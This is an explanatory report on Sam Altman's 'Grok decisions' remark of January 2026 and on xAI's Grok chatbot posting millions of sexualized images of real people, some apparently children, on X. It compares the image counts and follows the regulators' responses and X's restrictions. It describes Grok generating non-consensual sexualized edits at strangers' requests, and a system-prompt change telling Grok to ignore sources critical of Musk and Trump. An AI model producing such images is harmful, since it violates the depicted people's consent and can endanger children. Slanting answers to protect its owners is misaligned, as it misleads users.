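# Sam Altman's "Grok decisions" remark of January 2026 and the Grok image controversy

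## What Altman said on 20 January 2026 and what he was taken to mean

The "Grok decisions" remark is a single sentence that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted on X on 20 January 2026 during an argument with Elon Musk. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, owns X (formerly Twitter), and founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. Grok, xAI's chatbot and image generator, has its own website and app, as well as an account on X that replies to users in public. Since late December 2025, that account had been posting sexualized pictures of real people, some of them apparently children, at other users' request. Several reporters took Altman to be referring to those pictures.

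Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with several others in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* traces their rift to 2017, when Musk proposed taking full control of the lab. Musk left the board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. In January 2026 he was seeking up to $134 billion in a lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit-making, with jury selection due in late April. OpenAI had just accused him in a blog post of harassing it to help his own AI company. The two men were therefore arguing on X as business rivals and opponents in court, and each had an obvious interest in making the other's products look dangerous.

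SpaceX acquired Musk's company xAI later in 2026 and adopted the name SpaceXAI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*. By November the AI subsidiary was called SpaceXSI. At the time of the remark, most people still called it xAI.

### The exchange

The argument began on Monday 19 January, the day before Altman joined it, when Musk shared a report about a man who had held delusional conversations with ChatGPT before a murder-suicide. NDTV (2026) reported that Musk called the case "diabolical" and wrote that AI should "not pander to delusions".

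On Tuesday Musk reposted a broader claim from DogeDesigner, an influencer account that mostly covers cryptocurrency, that nine deaths were linked to ChatGPT and that in five of them its conversations had allegedly led to suicide, with teenagers among the dead. Musk added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." DogeDesigner gave no source for the numbers, and Forbes' *Musk And Altman Clash Over AI Safety* could not verify them. But Business Insider's *The gloves are off* reported at least eight wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI, all alleging that ChatGPT had worsened someone's mental health. A lawsuit is only an allegation, though, and "linked to" can cover anything from a chatbot that encouraged a suicide to one that a person happened to use in the weeks before.

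Altman replied some hours later by quoting Musk's post, and mostly defended ChatGPT. He complained that Musk sometimes called the chatbot too restrictive and now called it too relaxed. He wrote that almost a billion people used it and that some of them might be "in very fragile mental states". He described the deaths as tragic and complicated situations that deserved respect. He said OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users while keeping its tools useful for everybody else, which he called "genuinely hard".

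Altman then turned to Musk's own products, beginning with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot," he wrote. He said he had ridden in a car using it only once, and his first thought was that it was "far from a safe thing for Tesla to ...".

Altman's figure has the same weakness as the one he was answering. Forbes compared it with a 2024 report in which the US road-safety regulator tied Autopilot to nearly 1,000 crashes, more than two dozen of them fatal. Public databases that also draw on court filings and news stories give higher totals, and they include crashes in which someone reported that the system was running shortly before impact. Altman's "apparently" suggests he was repeating a number he had seen somewhere. Musk has long argued that Autopilot saves lives by reducing human error.

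Altman's next sentence was about Grok: "I won't even start on some of the Grok decisions." He closed with a jab at Musk: "You take 'every accusation is a confession' so far." The saying means that people tend to accuse others of what they are guilty of themselves.

### What "the Grok decisions" referred to

Altman wrote only those ten words about Grok. He did not mention images, children or a regulator, and he did not say whose decisions he meant or when they were made. He brought up a subject by declining to discuss it, an old rhetorical trick that works only if the audience already knows what the subject is.

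Reporters differed in how explicitly they linked the remark to the image controversy. *Sam Altman Points Fingers At Tesla Autopilot, Grok Issues* (Sri, 2026), a story for the investor site Stocktwits, was the most explicit. It said Altman was "referring to" the recent surge of non-consensual explicit images from Grok, and added that the images had prompted inquiries in Europe, India and Malaysia. Forbes was nearly as explicit, describing Altman as "blasting Grok" and noting in the same sentence that the chatbot was being criticized for non-consensual sexual imagery. *Sam Altman Slams Elon Musk, Tesla Over Autopilot Crash Deaths* (Shaikh, 2026) made the same connection in passing. NDTV's reporters mentioned the remark and the image scandal a few lines apart and left readers to connect them.

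Other outlets quoted the remark without interpreting it, including The Independent, Business Insider and TechRadar, whose *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026) called it an "especially pointed aside". *Sam Altman Raises Questions Over Tesla Autopilot After Elon Musk Blames ChatGPT*, from the motoring site DriveSpark, interpreted it more broadly, as aimed at Grok's "misleading, illegal, offensive, and unfiltered content" in general.

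None of these reporters quoted Altman or OpenAI on what the sentence meant. Business Insider asked representatives of both men for comment and got no immediate reply. The link to the images is therefore the journalists' inference and has to be judged on the circumstances.

The timing strongly suggests that Altman meant the images, which were by far the biggest story about Grok in the first three weeks of January. Reuters reported on 3 January that the chatbot was producing large numbers of nearly nude pictures of real people. Within days politicians were condemning it. A round-up by Fortune (2026) on 6 January included the speaker of the Polish parliament, who said he almost wanted Grok to undress him too, so that people would see the need for a new online safety law. On 14 January X announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. On 16 January, four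 days before Altman's post, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Anyone who read the words "Grok decisions" on X that week would have thought of the images first, and Altman must have known that.

Altman's wording also fits this reading. He had just complained that Tesla should not have released Autopilot, and "decisions" in the next sentence continues his criticism of what Musk's companies chose to release. For Grok, the obvious recent example was the image-editing tool that xAI had opened to everyone on X the month before.

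But he wrote "some of" and the plural "decisions", and he could have meant other controversies involving Grok. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it after people pointed it out. Fortune (2025) also reported Babuschkin's explanation that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Later in 2025 Grok repeated false claims about a "white genocide" and called itself a mechanical Hitler. Musk had also put Grok into Tesla cars, and Altman may have been thinking of that because he had just been writing about Tesla.

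The most plausible reading is that Altman meant the images above all and was happy for readers to add whatever else they remembered. It is not plausible that he meant only the older episodes, given the week he wrote it. Still, the remark is weak evidence about the images, because Altman disclosed nothing about how xAI had reached its decisions and there is no sign that he knew more about them than any other reader of the news.

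NDTV and Stocktwits both reported that Altman would "not even start on some of the Grok decisions". His post used the first person, "I won't", but the meaning is the same.

### Whether either man took it further

Musk "did not appear to respond" to Altman's message, according to Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide*, and none of the other early reports mentions a reply from him about Grok.

Altman does not seem to have explained the remark later either, although he had several chances in 2026. The best was the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which opened in Oakland, California, in late April. Musk, the first witness, presented himself as an advocate of AI safety, and Grok's record was an obvious way to challenge that. But according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), published on 30 April, nobody had yet mentioned the non-consensual images in court. OpenAI's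 lead counsel, William Savitt, had only suggested that Grok's training material included racist and sexist content. Axios guessed that OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft might be saving the subject for later, or might be avoiding it because the law on chatbot behaviour is so unsettled. The second explanation is plausible, since OpenAI was itself defending lawsuits over what ChatGPT had told people. Musk's lawyers tried to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial altogether but failed, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

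Altman testified on 12 May. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes him rebutting attacks on his leadership. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) focuses on Musk's attempts to control OpenAI and includes Altman's claim that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Musk said he would appeal.

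Altman and Musk quarrelled on X again in July, this time over Apple's trade-secrets lawsuit against OpenAI and Musk's plans for data centres in space. In October Altman did comment on a Grok reply, one that described Jesus as the Son of God. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026), his point was that people should not treat AI as a religious authority.

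### The editing feature

Grok had been able to generate images since August 2024, and by May 2025 people were already reporting that users were getting it to redraw women in bikinis or lingerie. In December 2025, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, which made them available to anyone with an account, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (2026).

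Somebody posted a photo on X, perhaps of herself. Another user, possibly a stranger, replied to it, tagging Grok's account and describing the change he wanted. Grok then posted an altered version of the photo in the same thread. The woman in the photo did not have to agree, and anyone reading the thread could see the result, including her friends and colleagues. X also had an "Edit image" function that could produce the same kind of picture without a public request.

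Apps for undressing people in photos had been around since at least 2023, but a user had to find one, upload a photo and decide whether to show the result to anyone. X had the photos, the editing tool and the audience in one place, and the edited images were published automatically. David Thiel, formerly chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" any other AI service for altering images. He attributed the speed and scale at which sexual images spread to the December merger.

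On 22 January, two days after Altman's post, The New York Times (2026) published an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok had posted just over three million sexualized images in a matter of days. Altman could not have been relying on that number, but it was already clear when he posted that the problem was large.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Arguments about Grok often go wrong because people use one word for several things. A *sexualized image* is an image that a particular study classed as sexual under its own definition, so two researchers can reach very different totals without either making a mistake. The image need not show nudity, break a law or depict a real person. A *non-consensual intimate image* is a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person, created or shared without that person's consent, whether a camera or an AI produced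 it. *Child sexual abuse material*, or CSAM, is sexual imagery of children that meets a legal definition, which varies by country. *Nudification* is the use of AI to alter a photo of a clothed person so that they appear undressed or nearly so.

If a woman posts a photo of herself in a winter coat and a stranger has Grok redraw her in underwear, the stranger has used Grok for nudification. Almost any researcher would call the result a sexualized image. It is also a non-consensual intimate image, because people can recognise the woman and she never agreed to it, though some countries' laws may set a higher bar, such as requiring nudity. If the stranger instead asks for an invented woman in the same underwear, the picture is still a sexualized image, but it is neither nudification nor a non-consensual intimate image, because it shows no real person. If a former partner posts a genuine nude photo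 of the woman, he has shared a non-consensual intimate image without any nudification. If the person in the winter coat is a child, the altered picture may be CSAM.

A picture of a child can be plainly sexualized and still fall short of a country's legal definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). By mid-January, Australia's online safety regulator had reviewed some of the Grok images as possible child exploitation material and found that none so far met the legal threshold, according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). In the United States, the best-known early case was an image of two young girls in sexualized clothing, which Grok generated and posted on 28 December. *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (Ars Technica, 2026) says that such output could count as CSAM under US law. Many people also cited an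 "apology" on Grok's account that conceded a possible breach of those laws. Ars Technica pointed out that a user had prompted Grok to write it and that xAI had not posted it. It is therefore not evidence of what the company knew or accepted.

### Official action on the day of the remark

Sri's phrase about inquiries in Europe, India and Malaysia was accurate on 20 January. In Europe, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and prosecutors in Paris had begun investigating, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, had only ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that the order was not a new formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission opened one six days after Altman's post. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information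 Commissioner's Office, opened investigations in February.

| Authority | Action | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Under way by 20 January** | | |
| Paris prosecutors | Confirmed an investigation | 2 January |
| India's IT ministry | Sent X a formal notice | 3 January |
| European Commission | Ordered X to retain documents | 8 January |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok temporarily | 10 January |
| Malaysia | Restricted access to Grok temporarily | 11 January |
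| Ofcom (UK) | Opened a formal investigation | 12 January |
| California's attorney general | Announced an investigation | 14 January |
| California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | 16 January |
| **After 20 January** | | |
| European Commission | Opened formal proceedings | 26 January |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Opened formal investigations | 3 February |

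## How many sexualized images Grok posted

Grok posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualized images of women on X in about a week and a half around New Year 2026, or 3 million counting images of everyone. Outsiders made both estimates by collecting a sample of Grok's public posts, sorting the images with software and scaling up the result. Four such counts circulated in January. They covered different days and different kinds of images, but people often quoted them as if they measured the same thing.

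### The first count

AI Forensics, a European non-governmental organisation, published the first large count on 5 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok's account had posted between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering by content. About 8,500 users had requested them. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to classify whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether the person was a recognisable public figure, and whether the person was in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini.

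People appeared in 94% of the images. In 53% of all the images, someone wore minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions. This supports these figures, but a share of about one half, measured on 100 images, has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the check could have missed a modest bias in the software.

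Gemini also classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing somebody who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the children in Grok's images looked younger than five.

AI Forensics also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Only a quarter of them, or slightly more, asked for an image. The rest asked Grok a question or asked for something else. The group's web page, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), calls the posts "requests", which has led people to think that the group studied 50,000 requests for images.

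### The estimate of three million

The best-known figure comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published on 22 January. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classified them using AI and some manual review, according to *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (MLex, 2026).

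CCDH defined a sexualized image broadly enough to include an ordinary holiday photo in a swimsuit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the full definition, which covers photorealistic images showing a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the table behind the estimate. CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualized, and 101 of them as sexualized images of likely children. It then assumed that the other 4.6 million images had the same make-up as the sample. Its published results imply a more exact total of about 4,621,000, so each image in the sample stood for about 231 images on X:

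- 4,621,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 231
- 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualized images
- 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300 sexualized images of likely children

CCDH reported 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 sexualized images of children over eleven days. It averaged these over the 15,840 minutes in that period to get 190 sexualized images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds. Grok's output rose steeply during the period, so the pace was much slower at the start and faster later on.

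The figure of 23,338 is much less precise than it looks, because it is based on only 101 images. Another random sample of the same size would probably have contained a few more or a few less. For rare cases like these, the count typically varies by about its square root, which here is ten. A 95% range is about twice that in each direction, or 81 to 121 images, which multiplied by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000. For all sexualized images, the 95% range is only about 30,000 either side of three million, because the sample contained so many of them.

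Those ranges assume that CCDH classified every image correctly. Classifier error adds further uncertainty, which a bigger sample would not reduce because the software would keep making the same mistakes. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for its classifier, a measure that reflects both images wrongly flagged as sexualized and sexualized images missed. If the two kinds of mistake balance out, the total is still right. If all the mistakes were false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million, and if all were misses, about 3.3 million. This uncertainty is ten times that from sampling.

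The problem is worse for the images of children, because the category is small and age is hard to judge. If the software mistook one in 500 of the sexualized adults for a child, it would add about 26 false cases, a quarter of the 101. Manual review can remove such errors, but reviewers who look only at flagged images will not find the children the software missed. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH included only people who were "clearly under the age of 18". CCDH may therefore also have undercounted on purpose, since many teenagers are not clearly under 18.

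Bouchaud's lower count is another reason for caution. Among 20,000 images, Bouchaud found 30 of girls and young women in minimal attire, while CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in a sample of the same size. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the samples came from partly different days, and CCDH also counted sexual poses and situations. At Bouchaud's rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of the kind he counted. It seems safe to say that Grok posted thousands of sexualized images of apparent children, and probably more than ten thousand.

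### The New York Times' count

The New York Times published a separate estimate on the same day as CCDH's, in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The estimate started from data gathered by Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, the day Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. It posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days beginning on the 31st. At the peak it posted nearly 600,000 a day, according to a chart in The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

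The journalists ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the image was sexual. Going by the links in the article, these were Grounding DINO, an open-source tool for detecting objects in images, and the moderation tool made by Altman's company, OpenAI. The journalists then checked a selection by hand and concluded that at least 41% of the 525,000 images were sexualized images of women. 41% of 4.4 million is 1.8 million, and they called this estimate conservative.

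Their total also supports CCDH's, since the two are about as close as one could expect. By their count, Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days. CCDH's count was 4.6 million in eleven days, and the two extra days came before the surge.

### The 6,700 images an hour

Many articles about Grok cite a figure of 6,700 images an hour. It comes from Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, and Bloomberg was the first to publish it, on 7 January. Bloomberg Law's version of the story, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), is time-stamped 11:00 UTC. The Star reprinted the story in full a day later as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

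Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and found that it was posting about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour. Others have since left out that description. For example, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that Grok was generating over 6,700 images an hour, which sounds like its whole output.

Oh's count is hard to judge because Bloomberg did not explain how she classified the images or what she meant by suggestive. She also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, by far the highest share anybody reported. If both her numbers are right, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, while the total from Conger and colleagues works out at about 20,000. Oh may have counted on a slow day, or she may have seen only part of Grok's output, and that part could have been unusually sexual. Her count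 of 6,700 an hour looks low, if anything, since CCDH's estimate comes to about 11,400 sexualized images an hour. Her 85% deserves less trust than the shares the other three teams reported.

Some even earlier counts were much smaller. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, cites two of them. The AI-detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one non-consensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December, and another researcher catalogued almost 500 cases. Copyleaks's figure covers only the images it observed, at the very start of the surge.

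### Why 65%, 53% and 41% can all be right

| Count | Dates of the images | Images classified | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Anyone in revealing clothing or a sexual situation, or sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexual images of women | 41% |

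The estimates differ much less if one counts only images of women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, and 81% of 53% is 43%. CCDH estimated that almost two million of its three million images showed women, according to The Independent, and two million is 43% of 4.6 million. The New York Times found at least 41%. The best reason to believe these figures is that three teams got nearly the same answer with different software and partly different dates. They could still share a bias, since all three used AI models to sort the images.

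The rest of the gap comes from men and children, whom CCDH and AI Forensics counted and The New York Times did not. CCDH's share is also higher than Bouchaud's because CCDH included fully dressed people in sexual positions. The dates may matter too, since six of Bouchaud's eight days came before Musk posted his bikini picture. Many people may well have put themselves or their friends in bikinis as a joke after that.

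### Two common misreadings

"Minimal attire" describes what the person in the finished picture is wearing, whether or not Grok removed any clothing. Bouchaud's software did not compare that picture with the original. If a woman posted a photo of herself in a bikini and asked Grok to add a sunset, the result would count towards the 53%, as would a picture of a swimsuit model Grok had made up. The figure therefore does not show that half of Grok's images were nudification.

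People have misread CCDH's figure of three million in a similar way. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes all three million images as non-consensual, but CCDH did not measure consent. Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, which fits CCDH's definition of a sexualized image if it was realistic enough.

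The second misreading is to treat the estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children as a count of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* made this mistake when it reported that Grok had created such material every 41 seconds. CCDH did not apply a legal test, since it counted an image as sexualized if it showed a child in swimwear. Its researchers also tried to avoid viewing material that might be CSAM, which suggests that they were not trying to count it.

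CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, encouraged the confusion. He called Grok an "industrial-scale machine for the production of sexual abuse material" (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). He then said that stripping a woman without her permission is sexual abuse, so he was using the phrase in a moral sense broader than the legal one. Some of the images of children may well have been illegal somewhere, but we can't determine how many from these studies.

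The 2% figure from AI Forensics also needs careful reading because it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. The group explained in a footnote to a later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), that the people in that 2% were "not necessarily in minimal attire". The relevant number for this controversy is the 30 images that Bouchaud picked out by hand.

### What the counts cannot show

None of the teams could say how many of the people pictured had agreed to the images. CCDH did not examine users' requests or the original photos, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a real photo or invented a person, or whether the original was already sexual. SpaceDaily noted that its report gave no figure for images made without consent.

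There is good indirect evidence that consent was often missing. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. The most common words in the requests for images included "her", "remove" and "bikini". But the 97.5% covers every kind of request, including requests to check a politician's claim, so multiplying it by three million would not give a valid count of victims.

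CCDH's data do not distinguish sexualized images that people made of themselves for fun from those that strangers made of them. In a case Bloomberg reported, a 23-year-old student had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar, and on New Year's Day she woke up to find that two strangers had used Grok to alter it. The first had removed the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the second had made the result more revealing. She and her friends reported the images to X, but she never got an answer.

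But a count that excludes every image whose original was already sexual would leave out some women who did not consent to what Grok made. A costume performer who publishes erotic pictures of herself told Bloomberg that users took this as permission to have Grok sexualize her in ways she had not agreed to.

The counts also cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Its app and website let people make images in private, and Conger and colleagues found that users could still generate sexual content there after X restricted the public account. AI Forensics found that private Grok output was far more explicit, with full nudity and sexual acts. In June, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) described a report that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that may be legal fiction or pictures of invented adults, so the figure doesn't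 show how many victims there were, but it suggests that the public images were a small part of what people used Grok for.

### Musk's "literally zero"

On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok ..." He added that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, according to the Reuters report in Firstpost's *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026).

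Musk's denial covers only what he knew, and only images of naked children. The children in the public images that AI Forensics and CCDH described were mostly in bikinis or other revealing clothes, so the two studies do not directly contradict him, but they do show that his denial did not address the main complaint. Gilmour reports that on 15 January, the day after Musk's post, 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly available on X. Engadget adds that even after X took a post down, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

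The strongest evidence against Musk comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British organisation that identifies child sexual abuse material online and reports it to the police. A week before his post, the IWF announced that users of a dark-web forum were sharing sexualized and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 and boasting that they had made them with Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) quotes Ngaire Alexander, head of the IWF's hotline, as saying the criminal imagery "appears to have been created using the tool".

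Alexander said that the images belonged to Category C, the least severe of the three categories in UK law, and that a user had then used them as a starting point for much more extreme material. Roch Valley Radio also quotes her as saying that the IWF had not found the images on X. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the IWF considered the images clearly illegal but had found no clearly illegal material from the Grok chatbot on X.

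This evidence is weak in that the link to Grok rests largely on what anonymous criminals said about their own work, and the word "appears" is cautious. Read very literally, Musk's word "naked" also does not quite cover a topless child. Still, he was probably wrong if he meant that no such images existed. If he meant only that he had not heard of any, he had missed a week of headlines about his own product, including NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery' of kids* (2026).

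That same month, AI Forensics reported private Grok images of apparent minors to the French authorities. In November, two Democratic state attorneys general sued Musk's companies, alleging that the way the companies built Grok had led to a proliferation of CSAM, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The states have yet to prove this in court.

### Who did the counting

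CCDH and AI Forensics both campaign for stricter rules on technology companies, and both gain attention when they report large numbers. AI Forensics receives core grants from Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Limelight. CCDH asks the public for donations on its website.

X sued CCDH in 2023, claiming that it had illegally collected data for a study that found more hate speech on the platform after Musk bought it. A judge dismissed the case, and X's appeal was pending in January 2026. The dispute gave CCDH reasons to dislike X and X reasons to discredit CCDH.

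The history matters less because The New York Times, using its own data and software, got almost the same share for women. CCDH's influence shows mainly in its broad definition and in Ahmed's rhetoric, and readers can allow for both. X and xAI had every image, request and original photo, so they were best placed to correct the estimates, but they did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment.

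### Grok and specialist nudification tools

Specialist sites had been producing fake sexual images of real people for years, but none that researchers have measured published them nearly as fast as Grok. Oh found that the other top five websites "averaged" 79 new undressing images an hour while Grok was posting 6,700. Bloomberg's wording could mean 79 for each site or 79 for all five together. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats 79 as the total, which would mean Grok posted about 85 times as many as the five sites combined. If 79 is the average per site, Grok posted about 17 times as many as the five combined.

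Two 2026 studies of nudification communities allow a more detailed comparison. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for such images. The count covered 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March. At CCDH's average rate, Grok posted that many sexualized images in a little over two hours. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) counted 119,418 comments with an image or video in another 4chan community over 165 days between June and November 2025, before the Grok surge. That is about 720 a day. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not view the files, so some may have been harmless.

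This comparison mixes different kinds of material, though. Cui and colleagues counted only sexually explicit material, a third of it video, while most of what people complained about on X was images of bikinis and underwear. Comparing only explicit images would give a much less lopsided result, but nobody has the data to do that.

On the 4chan board, as in a Grok thread, somebody posts a photo, says what they want, and gets the altered picture in reply. On 4chan the reply comes from a volunteer with the right software, a powerful enough graphics card and the patience to learn how to use them. A small group does most of this work, and its most productive member made 780 of the items. Grok replaced the volunteer with a free service that answered anybody within the thread. The images in Bouchaud's sample were spread more widely among users, with 20,000 images coming from 8,500 people, an average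 of between two and three each.

Ordinary people made up 56% of the targets on the 4chan board, whereas earlier studies of specialist sites had found mostly celebrities. Cui and colleagues think this shift is partly because a single photo is now enough, where older methods needed about 20. Grok also needed only one photo. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in 6% of Grok's images, but this is not directly comparable with the 4chan figure, because Bouchaud's sample included non-sexual images and Cui's team counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity.

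Stricter rules for Grok would have little effect on the 4chan board. Its users mostly rely on open models, which they can run on their own computers, where no company can refuse their requests. Stable Diffusion and its variants produced 42% of the fully AI-generated images there, and a model called Wan produced two-thirds of the videos. The researchers saw only a few cases in which users had bypassed the limits of a mainstream service. But they began collecting data after X had tightened Grok's rules, so they could not have seen how people used it at its peak.

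It is also unclear whether Grok made more sexualized images than the specialist apps did. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos, with more than 705 million downloads between them, according to Ding and colleagues. Many of those apps probably do other things too, and the download figures don't show how many images were made. If one download in a hundred led to a single undressed photo, that would be seven million images, more than twice CCDH's estimate for Grok. Researchers could not have counted these images because users would have made them in private.

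## What X and xAI said and changed, and whether it worked

X and xAI first blamed the people who asked Grok for sexualized images, then restricted the tool in two steps, on 9 and 14 January 2026. The restrictions greatly reduced such images on Grok's public X account, where large numbers had appeared. They had much less effect on Grok's own website and app, where reporters were still finding sexual images of real women in June.

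### Warnings to users

For most of the first week, Grok's account posted more about the images than the people who ran it did. On 31 December it referred to "isolated cases" in which users had obtained pictures of minors in minimal clothing. Neither this post nor Grok's "apology" was a statement by the company. Musk at first laughed at the altered pictures, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

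On Saturday 3 January Musk changed his tone, writing that "anyone using Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. The same day, X's safety team warned users in an official statement that they could lose their accounts and face legal trouble if they asked Grok for CSAM. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the team neither apologised for what Grok had done nor promised to change it.

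Musk was treating Grok as a tool, like a camera, whose owner is responsible for the pictures. xAI's terms of service also make users responsible for whatever Grok produces. Unlike a camera, however, Grok published these pictures through its own account, on a platform owned by the same company. Musk's warning also covered only illegal content, and a picture of an adult in a bikini may be legal in the country where somebody requests it.

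Some evidence suggests that the warning had little effect. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, searched X for abusive requests made to Grok during one hour on 7 January, four days after Musk's post. CIR's *Grok'd* describes 1,625 of them, 72% of which concerned images of women. Almost all the requests about women were sexual, as were two-thirds of those about men. Many of the other requests about men asked Grok to humiliate the man in some other way, such as with a racial caricature.

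CIR found these requests by searching for keywords, so they are neither a complete count nor a fair sample of what people asked Grok to do. A keyword search also tends to find requests that resemble each other, so the same caution applies to CIR's finding that more than half used similar or repeated wording. Still, CIR seems right that many users were copying the same few blunt phrases, and that xAI could have blocked those within days without hindering people who wanted other pictures.

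Musk also accused governments that criticised Grok of wanting to censor X. This accusation is hard to reconcile with X's own rules, which already banned non-consensual sexual content, or with its decision on 14 January to forbid the kind of edit the governments had complained about. The accusation is stronger against Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok entirely, because a block also affects people who never made such an image.

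xAI answered many reporters with a stock message, "Legacy Media Lies". It sent this repeatedly to Reuters, which had asked detailed questions about how Grok handled sexual requests. As a result, outsiders have had to work out from Grok's behaviour what xAI changed and when.

### The paywall

On 9 January X limited the Grok account's image features to paying subscribers. In AI Forensics' data, verified users, most of whom pay for that status, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

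The limit applied only to the account that replies publicly. Bruna Horvath of NBC News found that people could still digitally undress strangers using Grok's standalone app, its website and the Grok tab inside X. CIR reported that the website required no login or bank card, and that its only age check was a box to tick. A CIR staff member uploaded a childhood photo of themselves, and Grok edited it to show the child in a bikini.

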